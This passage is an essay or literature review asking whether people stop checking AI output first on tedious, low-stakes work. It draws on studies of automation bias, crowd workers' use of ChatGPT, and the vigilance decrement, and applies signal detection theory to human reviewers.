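# Why people stop checking AI output first on tedious, low-stakes work

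## The claim and how checking is measured

People increasingly use AI systems for routine work such as meeting notes, email replies, reports and code, and someone then has to decide how closely to check the output. In a typical case, a notetaker (software that transcribes a call and picks out the key points) writes a one-page summary of a weekly project call, and the project manager forwards it to eleven colleagues without opening it. If the summary gives the wrong delivery date, colleagues will probably discover the mistake when someone misses the delivery.

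Checking, or review, means a person examines AI output closely enough to have a real chance of finding an error. Clicking "approve" or "send" is not enough. By that standard, the manager did not check the email, although it went out under their name.

One explanation is that the manager never wanted to write minutes and handed the job over to be rid of it. Reading the summary against their memory of the call would bring back a good part of the chore. Put generally, people stop checking first on tedious, low-stakes work, and they stop because not having to look was the point of delegating. That story bundles together three claims:

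1. The level claim: people check AI output less on tedious, minor work than on other work.
2. The decline claim: checking also falls faster on that work as people go on using the system.
3. The motive claim: both happen because people delegated the work in order to avoid looking at it.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. A manager who forwards the summary unread because six other things are due that afternoon checks as little as one who can't face reading it, so a low level of checking is no evidence about motive. The motive claim is also a little hard to reconcile with the decline claim, because someone who delegated purely to avoid looking would skip the first summary and have no checking left to reduce. The two fit together only if people check a new tool for a while to satisfy themselves that they can stop, and are most eager to stop where the work is dull.

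The motive is ordinary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that people may delegate to AI systems because it is convenient, so forcing them to do the work themselves would remove some of the benefit. This does not show that people who want to avoid writing something also want to avoid reading it, as the claim about motive requires.

### Tedium and stakes

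Tedium is how dull, repetitive or pointless a task feels to the person responsible for it. Stakes are how much is lost if an error goes uncaught. The two vary separately, although the phrase "tedious, low-stakes work" combines them.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Tedious** | Minutes of a routine meeting | The reference list of a court filing |
| **Interesting** | A playful image for a slide | A medical diagnosis |

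The reference list and the slide image are the most useful cases for testing the claim because they separate tedium from stakes. Confirming case names and page numbers is among the dullest legal tasks, but a fabricated reference can seriously harm a lawyer. If tedium stops people from checking, they should neglect the reference list much as they neglect the minutes. If low stakes are the reason, they should check the list carefully and accept the slide image unchecked, even if they enjoyed making it. Minutes and diagnoses differ in both tedium and stakes, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

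Workers seem to blur tedium and low stakes. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate tasks from their own jobs on five statements drawn from David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". One statement, "The task feels pointless", is about tedium, and another, "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change", is about stakes. Answers to all five correlated closely enough for the researchers to combine them into one score. Yet the tasks that scored high included processing loan applications and preparing legal documents, and one nurse rated recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful than ordering and interpreting tests. A mistake in any of these tasks can hurt someone. Ghia and colleagues warn that the score does not measure a task's objective value, since work that feels empty may serve compliance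 or accountability.

Perceived stakes, meaning what the checker believes the loss would be, can differ from actual stakes, and only perceived stakes can guide how carefully a person checks. Meeting notes are one example. Arielle Patrick, a partner at an advisory firm, told a conference covered by Fortune (2026) that her clients had repeatedly lost legal privilege, the protection that keeps confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of an opponent's hands. In her account, a notetaker had sent notes from a confidential meeting to a group with no lawyer copied in. This is one adviser's recollection and includes no count, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. It does show that meeting notes can become high-stakes without anyone deciding to treat them that way. Proofreading the notes would not have helped, because the harm came from who received them.

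Error rate and volume complicate the picture further. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the number of undetected errors in a period as

V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of outputs, p the probability that an output contains an error, and d the share of errors that reviewers detect. That share is the catch rate. Suppose an office sends out 500 AI-written summaries a year, one in ten has an error, and readers catch a fifth of those errors. Forty go through. If the same office files five court documents a year with the same error rate and nobody checks them at all, the expected number is one every two years. Dull work often comes in bulk, so small losses there can add up, and an estimate of the stakes for one summary understates the stakes of a habit. The error rate may pull the other way. If AI systems make fewer mistakes on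 routine text than on hard problems, people have a reason to check routine text less that has nothing to do with boredom. A fair test of the claim has to hold all of this steady, and few real workplaces oblige.

### Automation complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied people's failure to check automated systems long before chatbots, mostly in aviation and other monitoring work. Two of their terms recur in the literature on AI. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually after it has proved reliable. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself.

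The project manager shows complacency by no longer opening the summaries after forty accurate ones. Automation bias occurs if the manager opens the forty-first, sees a delivery date that doesn't match their own recollection, and accepts it without checking the calendar because the software is usually right. It can therefore happen even when the error is visible. Automation bias includes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice.

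Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to each. Complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This finding is in tension with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act mentions, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

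Neither complacency nor automation bias covers the motive claim. Complacency usually requires a system with a track record, and automation bias requires a suggestion that the person has at least taken in. Someone who hands over meeting minutes so as never to see them again meets neither condition. The motive claim therefore predicts that people will check dull work very little from the start, or at least that they will start checking less before the system has proved reliable.

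### What the measures can miss

No instrument records checking directly, so researchers use proxies, and many disagreements about whether people check arise because studies use different ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the error). They watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a silent error, which triggers no warning and is found only if someone looks for it.

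Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey-based study, asked people whether they verify AI output and how many sources they consult when they do. But people cannot report a lapse they did not notice. In the programming study, participants who had missed a silent error rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person's rating with that person's usual rating. Comparing the self-rated thoroughness of clerks and doctors, for example, would therefore tell us little. *Alignment Debt* also notes that most research on verifying AI output concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, which leaves tedious, low-stakes work thinly covered.

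Time spent is an ambiguous measure of checking, although it looks more objective. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI draft. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Judged by time alone, the second analyst looks more productive. Long times are also hard to interpret. In one study of physicians, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, access to AI drafts of replies to patients was associated with more time reading, no change in time replying, and longer replies. The physicians may have been scrutinising the drafts, or they may just have had more to read. Catching an error also lengthens a review, because the reviewer then has to fix it, so a link between long reviews and caught errors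 partly reflects time spent on repairs.

Studies in medicine often use edits to measure checking, since software can count the words a doctor changes in an AI-drafted note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Errors are unlikely to explain so wide a range, and much of it probably comes from taste and specialty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet lists, moving information under other headings and cutting boilerplate. A doctor may also read a draft carefully and leave it unchanged. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the physician apparently kept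 the draft's first paragraph word for word and added details about the patient to the second, which suggests the physician knew what the draft contained. Edit counts are weakest at showing whether doctors checked for omissions. As the review *For the record* observes, spotting an omission means recognising what is absent, and a summary can read well even if it leaves out the one decision that mattered.

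In software, the usual record of checking is the comments reviewers leave on a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged. The number of comments doesn't show how carefully someone checked, because a reviewer who reads every line may find nothing wrong and leave no comment, while one who skims may leave five about variable names. It also doesn't show what the comments were about. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security reviews, cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, addressed security. Security problems may have been rare, or reviewers may have been looking for other things.

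The amount of checking people do is a poor guide to whether errors get fixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in 65 of 71 tasks with a silent error, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Only 28 of the 71 ended with the error fixed. Participants who fixed it spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking.

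Approval rates are the easiest figures to misread, because they can rise either when drafts improve or when reviewers catch fewer errors. Suppose one draft in ten has an error, and the reviewer catches half of the errors and never rejects a sound draft. The approval rate is 95%. If the system improves until only one draft in fifty has an error, and the reviewer still catches half, the approval rate rises to 99%. It also rises to 99% if the drafts stay the same but the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors. In the notation above, the approval rate is 1 − pd, so approval data alone cannot determine p and d separately.

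Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the prompts in which the agent asks permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign of reflexive clicking, while granting that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The contrast suggests that users check plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a file listing. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Counting only individual approvals would make this change in how they check look like a decline in checking.

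Catch rates on planted errors avoid much of this problem. A planted error is a mistake that a researcher inserts on purpose, so the researcher knows how many there were to find. Nobody knows the total for natural errors, because the ones everyone missed were never recorded. When Anthropic swapped a dangerous command into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% caught it, which is far better evidence of poor checking than any approval rate.

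Planted errors have their own problems. Those testers worked in a purpose-built environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so the stakes may have felt close to zero. The error rate is often artificial too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design of the study by Biro and colleagues (2025), which gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors. That is more than one in five, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Lijo likewise cautions that planted errors can overstate detection. Catch rates also depend heavily on which errors are used. In the programming study, the share of participants who fixed the silent error ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Because a catch rate reflects the errors chosen as much as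 the people tested, it is most useful for comparisons that keep the errors alike and vary the tedium or the stakes.

### Four views of why checking thins out

The first view is the strongest form of the motive claim, that people delegate dull work to be rid of it and checking would bring some of it back. The second is that attention to uniform, mostly correct output declines over a session (the vigilance decrement), whatever the person's motive. The third is that light checking of minor work is a sensible use of limited time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a worker with no psychological bias may choose to check less. The fourth is that reduced checking is mostly explained by the system's reliability, the person's workload and the chance of having to answer for a mistake, and that tedium mainly coincides with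 these factors.

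## View one: people hand over work they do not want to read

The argument behind the motive claim has four steps:

1. A person gives a task to an AI system partly because doing it is unpleasant.
2. To check the output, they would have to read it, go back to the material behind it and compare the two. That revives part of the unpleasantness.
3. Their reason for delegating the task is therefore also a reason not to check it.
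4. If they think an error would cost little, nothing much pushes the other way, so they let the output through.

Step 2 is the weakest, since people who dislike writing something may not mind reading it. It is more convincing when checking means doing the job again. Someone checking an expense report, for example, has to match each line to a receipt, just as they would to fill it in. So if the view is right, people should skip checks that repeat the work more often than checks that take a glance, even when the tasks are equally dull and minor.

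One version of the view doesn't need step 2. Someone who thinks a task is pointless, such as writing a weekly status report that nobody opens, has no reason to care whether the report is correct, and may leave it unread even if they don't dread reading it. This is probably the view's strongest form, since the neglect is reasonable if the person is right about the report. But it turns a claim about tedium into one about perceived stakes, because errors in a document nobody needs do no harm.

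### Which work people want to be rid of

The best evidence for step 1 comes from Ghia and colleagues, who collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks from 202 workers, all of whom knew the tasks they rated well from their own occupations. Besides the statements about feeling pointless and nothing important changing, the pointlessness scale covered whether the task failed to serve the organisation's goals, whether the worker would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and whether they did it only for bureaucracy or appearances. Workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it. When a task was rated one standard deviation more pointless (roughly the step from an average task to one more pointless than five in six), this rating was 0.39 points higher. The link is clear but modest, as two tasks two standard deviations apart would differ by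 about 0.8 points.

The same workers rated how much of their collaboration an AI would need to complete each task effectively. Their ratings were 0.216 points lower for each standard deviation increase in a task's pointlessness. The question was about what the task requires, so the lower ratings don't show that workers wanted to stop checking. A worker might give a low rating because they expect the AI to get the task right, or because they don't care if it doesn't. A worker can also leave the AI alone while it works and still read all of its output.

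Workers' preferences about the AI's character are slightly more relevant to checking. Ghia and colleagues offered workers twelve pairs of opposed traits and compared the most pointless third of tasks with the least pointless third. For pointless tasks, workers leaned further towards an AI that is fast, simple, practical, decisive and rule-following, and cared less about explainability and extreme precision. Explanations are useful mainly to people who intend to read them, so the lower interest in explainability fits the view that people want to be rid of these tasks. But workers still valued politeness and empathy for these tasks, which would be odd if they never expected to deal with the AI.

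The legal task that scored as pointless, "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents", includes reviewing, so some of what those workers found pointless was checking itself. Ghia and colleagues suggest using the score to help decide how much autonomy to give an AI agent. They add that if people often override the agent on a task that should need little involvement, the overrides could reveal a fault in the system. But people have to check the agent's work to know when to override it. If view one is right, they would rarely override it on loan applications, which also scored as pointless, however many the agent got wrong.

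A larger survey suggests that dislike of the work is less central. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and the average worker leaned towards automation on 46.1% of them. Workers who were at least moderately in favour could choose several reasons. They chose freeing up time for high-value work in 69.38% of cases, repetitiveness in 46.6%, better quality also in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. The more workers enjoyed a task, the less they wanted an AI to take it, with a correlation of −0.28 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But the most common reason was time, and a shortage of time can also discourage people from checking work they find fascinating.

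Workers could want a task automated and still want to be involved in it. On 47.5% of tasks, workers preferred more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. One worker Shao and colleagues interviewed imagined an AI assistant doing research for them, then added, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." That person wants to hand over the research but keep checking the answers, a combination that the argument from motive implies is unlikely.

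How much delegated work is dull is also uncertain. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same workers and tasks as Ghia and colleagues, but sorted the tasks by exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could plausibly perform them or speed them up. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom. Exposure measures only potential use, so this doesn't show what people actually delegate. But if people often hand over work they like, view one can't explain why they leave that output unchecked.

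### What workers say about their own scrutiny

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly about tasks they had done with it. The respondents gave 936 usable examples and reported thinking critically in 555 of them, about 59%. Critical thinking could include setting a goal or rewording a prompt as well as verifying the output, so a "yes" doesn't establish that the respondent checked the output.

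When respondents explained why they had not thought critically, 55 of the 319 described the task as trivial, giving examples such as social media posts and a summary of meeting minutes. This is decent support for the level claim, at least regarding stakes, but much weaker support for the motive claim, because a trivial task is unimportant but not necessarily dull. Other respondents cited their trust in the AI or reliance on it (83), the difficulty of inspecting its answers (58), lack of time (44), or checking being someone else's job (11). Lee and colleagues do not list reluctance to look at an unpleasant task again among the reasons. People may not admit to that reluctance or notice it in themselves, although in interviews some users do admit to skipping low-priority checks. Still, if avoidance were the main cause, it is a bit surprising that too few of the 319 respondents mentioned it for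 it to be listed as a category.

People apparently do check tedious work when they are worried enough about getting it wrong. One respondent, a pharmacist, used ChatGPT to help write her professional development records, a tedious task. She double-checked the output because the records went to a reviewer and a mistake could mean suspension. This is a single anecdote, but 116 respondents gave avoiding bad outcomes as a reason for thinking critically.

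Lee and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others fixed. Confidence in the AI's ability to do the task had a coefficient of −0.69, meaning that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds that a respondent reported thinking critically. Someone with a 60% chance of reporting it at one level of confidence would have about a 43% chance one point higher. Respondents with more confidence in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's answer, were more likely to report thinking critically.

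Task type made no significant difference, but this doesn't count against view one, because the types were creation, information and advice, which don't separate tedious tasks from interesting ones. Summarising a tedious meeting and learning about a fascinating new subject both count as information. The regression included no measure of tedium or stakes, so it can't show whether either mattered. Confidence in the AI may even be a proxy for tedium, because dull tasks are often easy. One respondent had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, knew it could do that without difficulty, and so never thought about the result. The survey data can't show whether this person was bored, confident or both.

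### What happens when correcting an error takes work

Experiments don't rely on people to describe their own diligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) cites one with 2,784 participants as evidence that a preference for mental shortcuts contributes to automation bias. Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran the experiment on Prolific, where researchers recruit paid participants, and reported it in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). The work was annotation, attaching labels or values to data, and it was dull by most standards. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants judged whether a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had in fact supplied the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

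Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the rest only had to mark it. If people avoid effort, the extra typing should make them more willing to accept the AI's figure. Those who had to type did make fewer corrections and let more errors through, though Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak. They also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results, at 68% against 66%, and did not change in the regression. Bengio and colleagues mention the missed errors but not the false corrections, which makes the result sound worse for human checking than it was.

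The extra work fell on people who had decided that a figure was wrong, or were about to, and didn't make looking at the table any harder. Some participants may have noticed a suspicious figure and let it go to avoid the typing. Others may have looked for the right figure, found that it matched the AI's, and withdrawn their objection, which would explain the drop in false corrections. The experiment therefore shows that effort affects what people do about a possible error, but not that a dull task makes them look less, because every participant had the same dull task. Participants also hadn't delegated anything, since a researcher gave them the AI's figures and paid them to check.

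Other parts of the experiment suggest that reluctance was not the main problem. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. A bigger or more attainable bonus might have helped, but people who are merely unwilling to look should respond to money at least a little. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but they were right only 31% of the time when spotting the error required understanding the annotation rules. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors than sceptics, which resembles Lee and colleagues' finding on confidence and has no obvious connection with tedium.

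### Crowd workers who hand over the task

Some crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, choose to pass their work to an AI, which is closer to the situation view one describes. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) reports on 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform who summarised abstracts of medical papers for a dollar each. The researchers picked the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. Using a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, they estimated that workers had produced 33–46% of the 46 summaries with a model's help.

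A larger follow-up on Prolific gave similar results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) first estimated AI use at about a third among 168 workers. They then assigned 720 others to different instructions and obstacles. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. A little extra effort therefore put some people off delegating, much as the extra typing put some annotators off correcting.

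Neither study measured whether these workers read what they submitted, but there are hints that some didn't read closely. The researchers flagged 31 of the 720 workers on strict grounds, either for finishing faster than seemed feasible or for pasting in leftovers from the ChatGPT web page. Only 11 of the 31 admitted to using a model, which is a reason to be wary of self-reports. If people conceal that they delegated a task, they may well conceal that they didn't check it.

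More recent evidence suggests the behaviour is much rarer outside laborious writing tasks. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The histories exclude other AI services, which most of the donors also used, so the true figure could be higher. As Sehgal and colleagues note, the two sets of results are compatible, because AI use can be common on one kind of task and rare overall.

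The evidence for this view is mixed. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer studies, which fits the idea that tedium drove them to it, but longer studies also have more questions to get help with. Workers who completed many studies a day were no more likely to use it, though they presumably have more reason to be bored. Workers also used AI more on better-paid studies. About 55% of the assisted submissions used AI for something personal, such as an attitude or preference, and these questions are not among the most laborious in a survey.

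The researchers who received this work approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. Where the instructions banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. They may have checked the work and found nothing wrong, or not checked it. Either way, a worker who submitted AI output unread had little risk of being refused payment, and that alone could explain why someone wouldn't read it.

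Researchers would need a different experiment to separate this motive from the other explanations. They could ask people which of several tasks they would like to hand to an AI, then honour the choice for a random half and give the other half AI drafts regardless of what they chose. The drafts would contain the same planted errors, with the same penalty for missing one. If people caught fewer errors on the tasks they had most wanted to hand over, even in the first draft and even when they trusted the AI no more than usual, avoidance would be the most likely cause. None of the studies above did this. Their results fit view one, but most fit equally well with the view that workers weigh the effort of checking against the likely loss.

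### Human labels and AI training

Both kinds of behaviour affect the data that developers use to train AI, whatever the motive. Developers often pay people to write example texts or label data, assuming that the results reflect human judgement. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had experience of crowdsourcing free text, 38 of whom had collected it to train machine learning models. Forty-four had noticed workers using AI, and six of those had left the suspect responses in their data without any special treatment. Many respondents recommended short, meaningful and engaging tasks to discourage AI use, so they evidently believe that tedium is part of the cause, but the survey didn't test whether the advice works.

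Text that workers pass on from a language model can be good but uniform. In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the original's key terms, against 31.2% for human ones, and were much more alike. They may satisfy a developer who wants competent summaries, but one who wants the variety of human writing will get less of it without knowing. Models trained on such text can lose the rarer patterns in human writing. This would be a small problem at 1% of submissions, but a serious one at a third, the share the summarising studies found.

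When developers ask people to review AI-suggested labels, the reviewers may all accept the same mistake. Developers commonly collect several judgements on each item and use the majority answer, which works well if people err at random. Suppose three annotators independently review a wrong label, with the catch rates that Beck and colleagues measured. For a swapped digit, a majority vote would raise the catch rate from 82% to about 91%. For an error that requires understanding the rules, it would lower the rate from 31% to about 23%. In about a third of those cases, all three annotators would approve the wrong label, and their agreement would look like evidence that it was right.

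## View two: attention fails when checking is monotonous

People who want to check can still fail at it. During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. Unlike people who delegate a job to avoid looking at it, these operators were doing the watching themselves.

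On the second view, people who review AI output also fail because they are looking for an occasional error in a long run of correct material. The monotony is in the checking, whereas in view one the tedium was in the original task. A designer who loves inventing product names may still find it monotonous to check 300 AI-generated ones for trademark clashes. View two predicts that the designer will catch fewer clashes further down the list, and view one gives no reason to expect that.

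### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his main experiment in 1948. He reduced the operators' job to watching a pointer move round a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer jumped a double step, which the observer had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, so about one step in a hundred was double. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

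Observers' accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The size of this vigilance decrement varies widely. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes curves from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to about 75%, while in the other two it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

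Most of the loss in detection comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that, for stationary signals, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. According to the National Academies, at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Teichner was fairly harsh about the evidence, partly because researchers often averaged detections over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

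Mackworth's variations on the experiment are more useful here than the basic curve. Observers who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detection rate jumped when it came. The call both interrupted and encouraged them, so it is hard to tell which helped. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption, because urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

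Another group also saw a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. Shalev reports that this made no difference. This is some evidence that higher perceived stakes don't keep attention from failing, although the danger was only simulated.

### Which tasks show the largest decline

*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1995 meta-analysis in which See and colleagues combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. They compared observers' sensitivity, their ability to tell signals from everything else, at the start and end of 138 experimental conditions. To put the studies on a common scale, they divided each change by a measure of the unexplained variation in scores. The average decline on this scale was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, and the vast majority of conditions showed some decline.

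The size of the decline depended on a combination of three features. The first was the event rate, which is the number of items per minute, including those that weren't signals. The second was whether observers had to compare each item with a remembered standard or had everything they needed in view. The third was whether the signal was sensory, such as a change in brightness, or cognitive, such as a particular digit. The predicted decline was largest for sensory signals compared with a remembered standard, rising from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For cognitive signals with everything in view, it rose to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, faster rates slightly reduced the decline.

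Checking an AI-drafted expense report against receipts on the same screen looks most like the cognitive task with everything in view. If so, reviewers' sensitivity should decline moderately over a session, and more if they have to work fast. The analogy is loose, though, because one of the "cognitive" tasks was to spot a zero among blurry digits, which is very different from noticing that a summary misreports who agreed to what.

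### Three explanations of the decline

The most established explanation is exhaustion. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about perceived mental workload, on which people rate vigilance tasks as a substantial mental burden as well as tedious. Exhaustion also explains why a break helps. But researchers can't observe the supply directly, so their main evidence that it has run down is the decline they are trying to explain.

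A second explanation is that monotony lets the mind disengage. Robertson and colleagues (1997) designed a task in which digits appear at a steady pace and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People get into a rhythm and press for the 3 as well. Those who made more of these errors also had more everyday lapses of attention, according to themselves or a relative. Bedi and colleagues (2024) object that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the task to test sustained attention well, and that the errors come from being too ready to respond. The objection may matter less for AI review, because someone clicking "approve" on one item after another is also too ready to respond.

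If disengagement causes the decline in attention, a reward should reduce it. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that it can. The exhaustion account has trouble explaining this result, because money shouldn't restore depleted mental resources, though people may hold some effort in reserve until they have a good reason to use it. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered their annotators had no meaningful effect, but the annotators judged only ten tables, so they had little time to lose focus.

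Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) combine elements of both explanations. They propose that the total supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. If so, executive control, the ability to keep to a goal and ignore distractions, should also weaken during a session. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this prediction and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. The result fits the theory, but exhaustion could also explain it if vigilance and control draw on the same supply.

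Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) note in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that the field still has no consensus. *The vigilance decrement* expresses doubt that a single cause will ever explain all the findings, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

### Failing to see errors and failing to object

When a checker's catch rate falls, they may have become worse at telling errors from sound text, or they may have become more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms (sound items that the checker wrongly flags) as well as hits (errors that the checker rightly flags). It assumes that each item gives the checker an impression of how wrong it looks. Errors look worse on average than sound items, but the two ranges overlap, so the checker needs a threshold, or criterion, for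 objecting. If H is the share of errors flagged and F the share of sound items flagged, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart errors and sound items look to the checker. The criterion, c, is zero when the checker's threshold is halfway between them, and rises as the checker demands more evidence before objecting.

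Suppose someone reviews a long batch of AI-written product descriptions. Early on, they flag 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct descriptions. An hour later, they flag 60% and 4%. The first two rows of the table show what has changed.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in the session** | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| **An hour later** | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
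| **Early standards, but a quarter of items unread** | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

The reviewer can still tell errors from sound text almost as well as before. If this small loss of sensitivity were the only change, they would still catch about 78% of the errors. Nearly all of the drop in errors caught comes from the stricter criterion, which makes them object less often.

In the last row, the catch rate is the same, but the reviewer keeps their original standards and approves every fourth description without reading it. The formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed for the descriptions the reviewer read. Anyone applying signal detection theory to AI review would need to watch for this, because unread output is the failure in question.

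Psychologists have argued since 1963 over whether a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity accounts for the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. By 1977, Swets had concluded in a review that the change in criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that sensitivity losses were much more common than earlier researchers had believed.

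Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) replied that many of those losses could be an artefact. People make almost no false alarms in easy tasks, so a stricter criterion mainly reduces hits, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words. One group saw only everyday objects among the animals, while the other also saw lures, which were animals without four legs. When the researchers compared only responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity did not fall.

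Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed the argument, and *The vigilance decrement* supports their objection that the argument ignores large parts of the literature. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion (more reluctance to report a signal) and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that later studies using this method found only the criterion and lapses to be robust predictors. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also favor the criterion explanation. Sensitivity probably declines in some demanding tasks, but the evidence for reluctance and lapses is now stronger.

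### Rare errors

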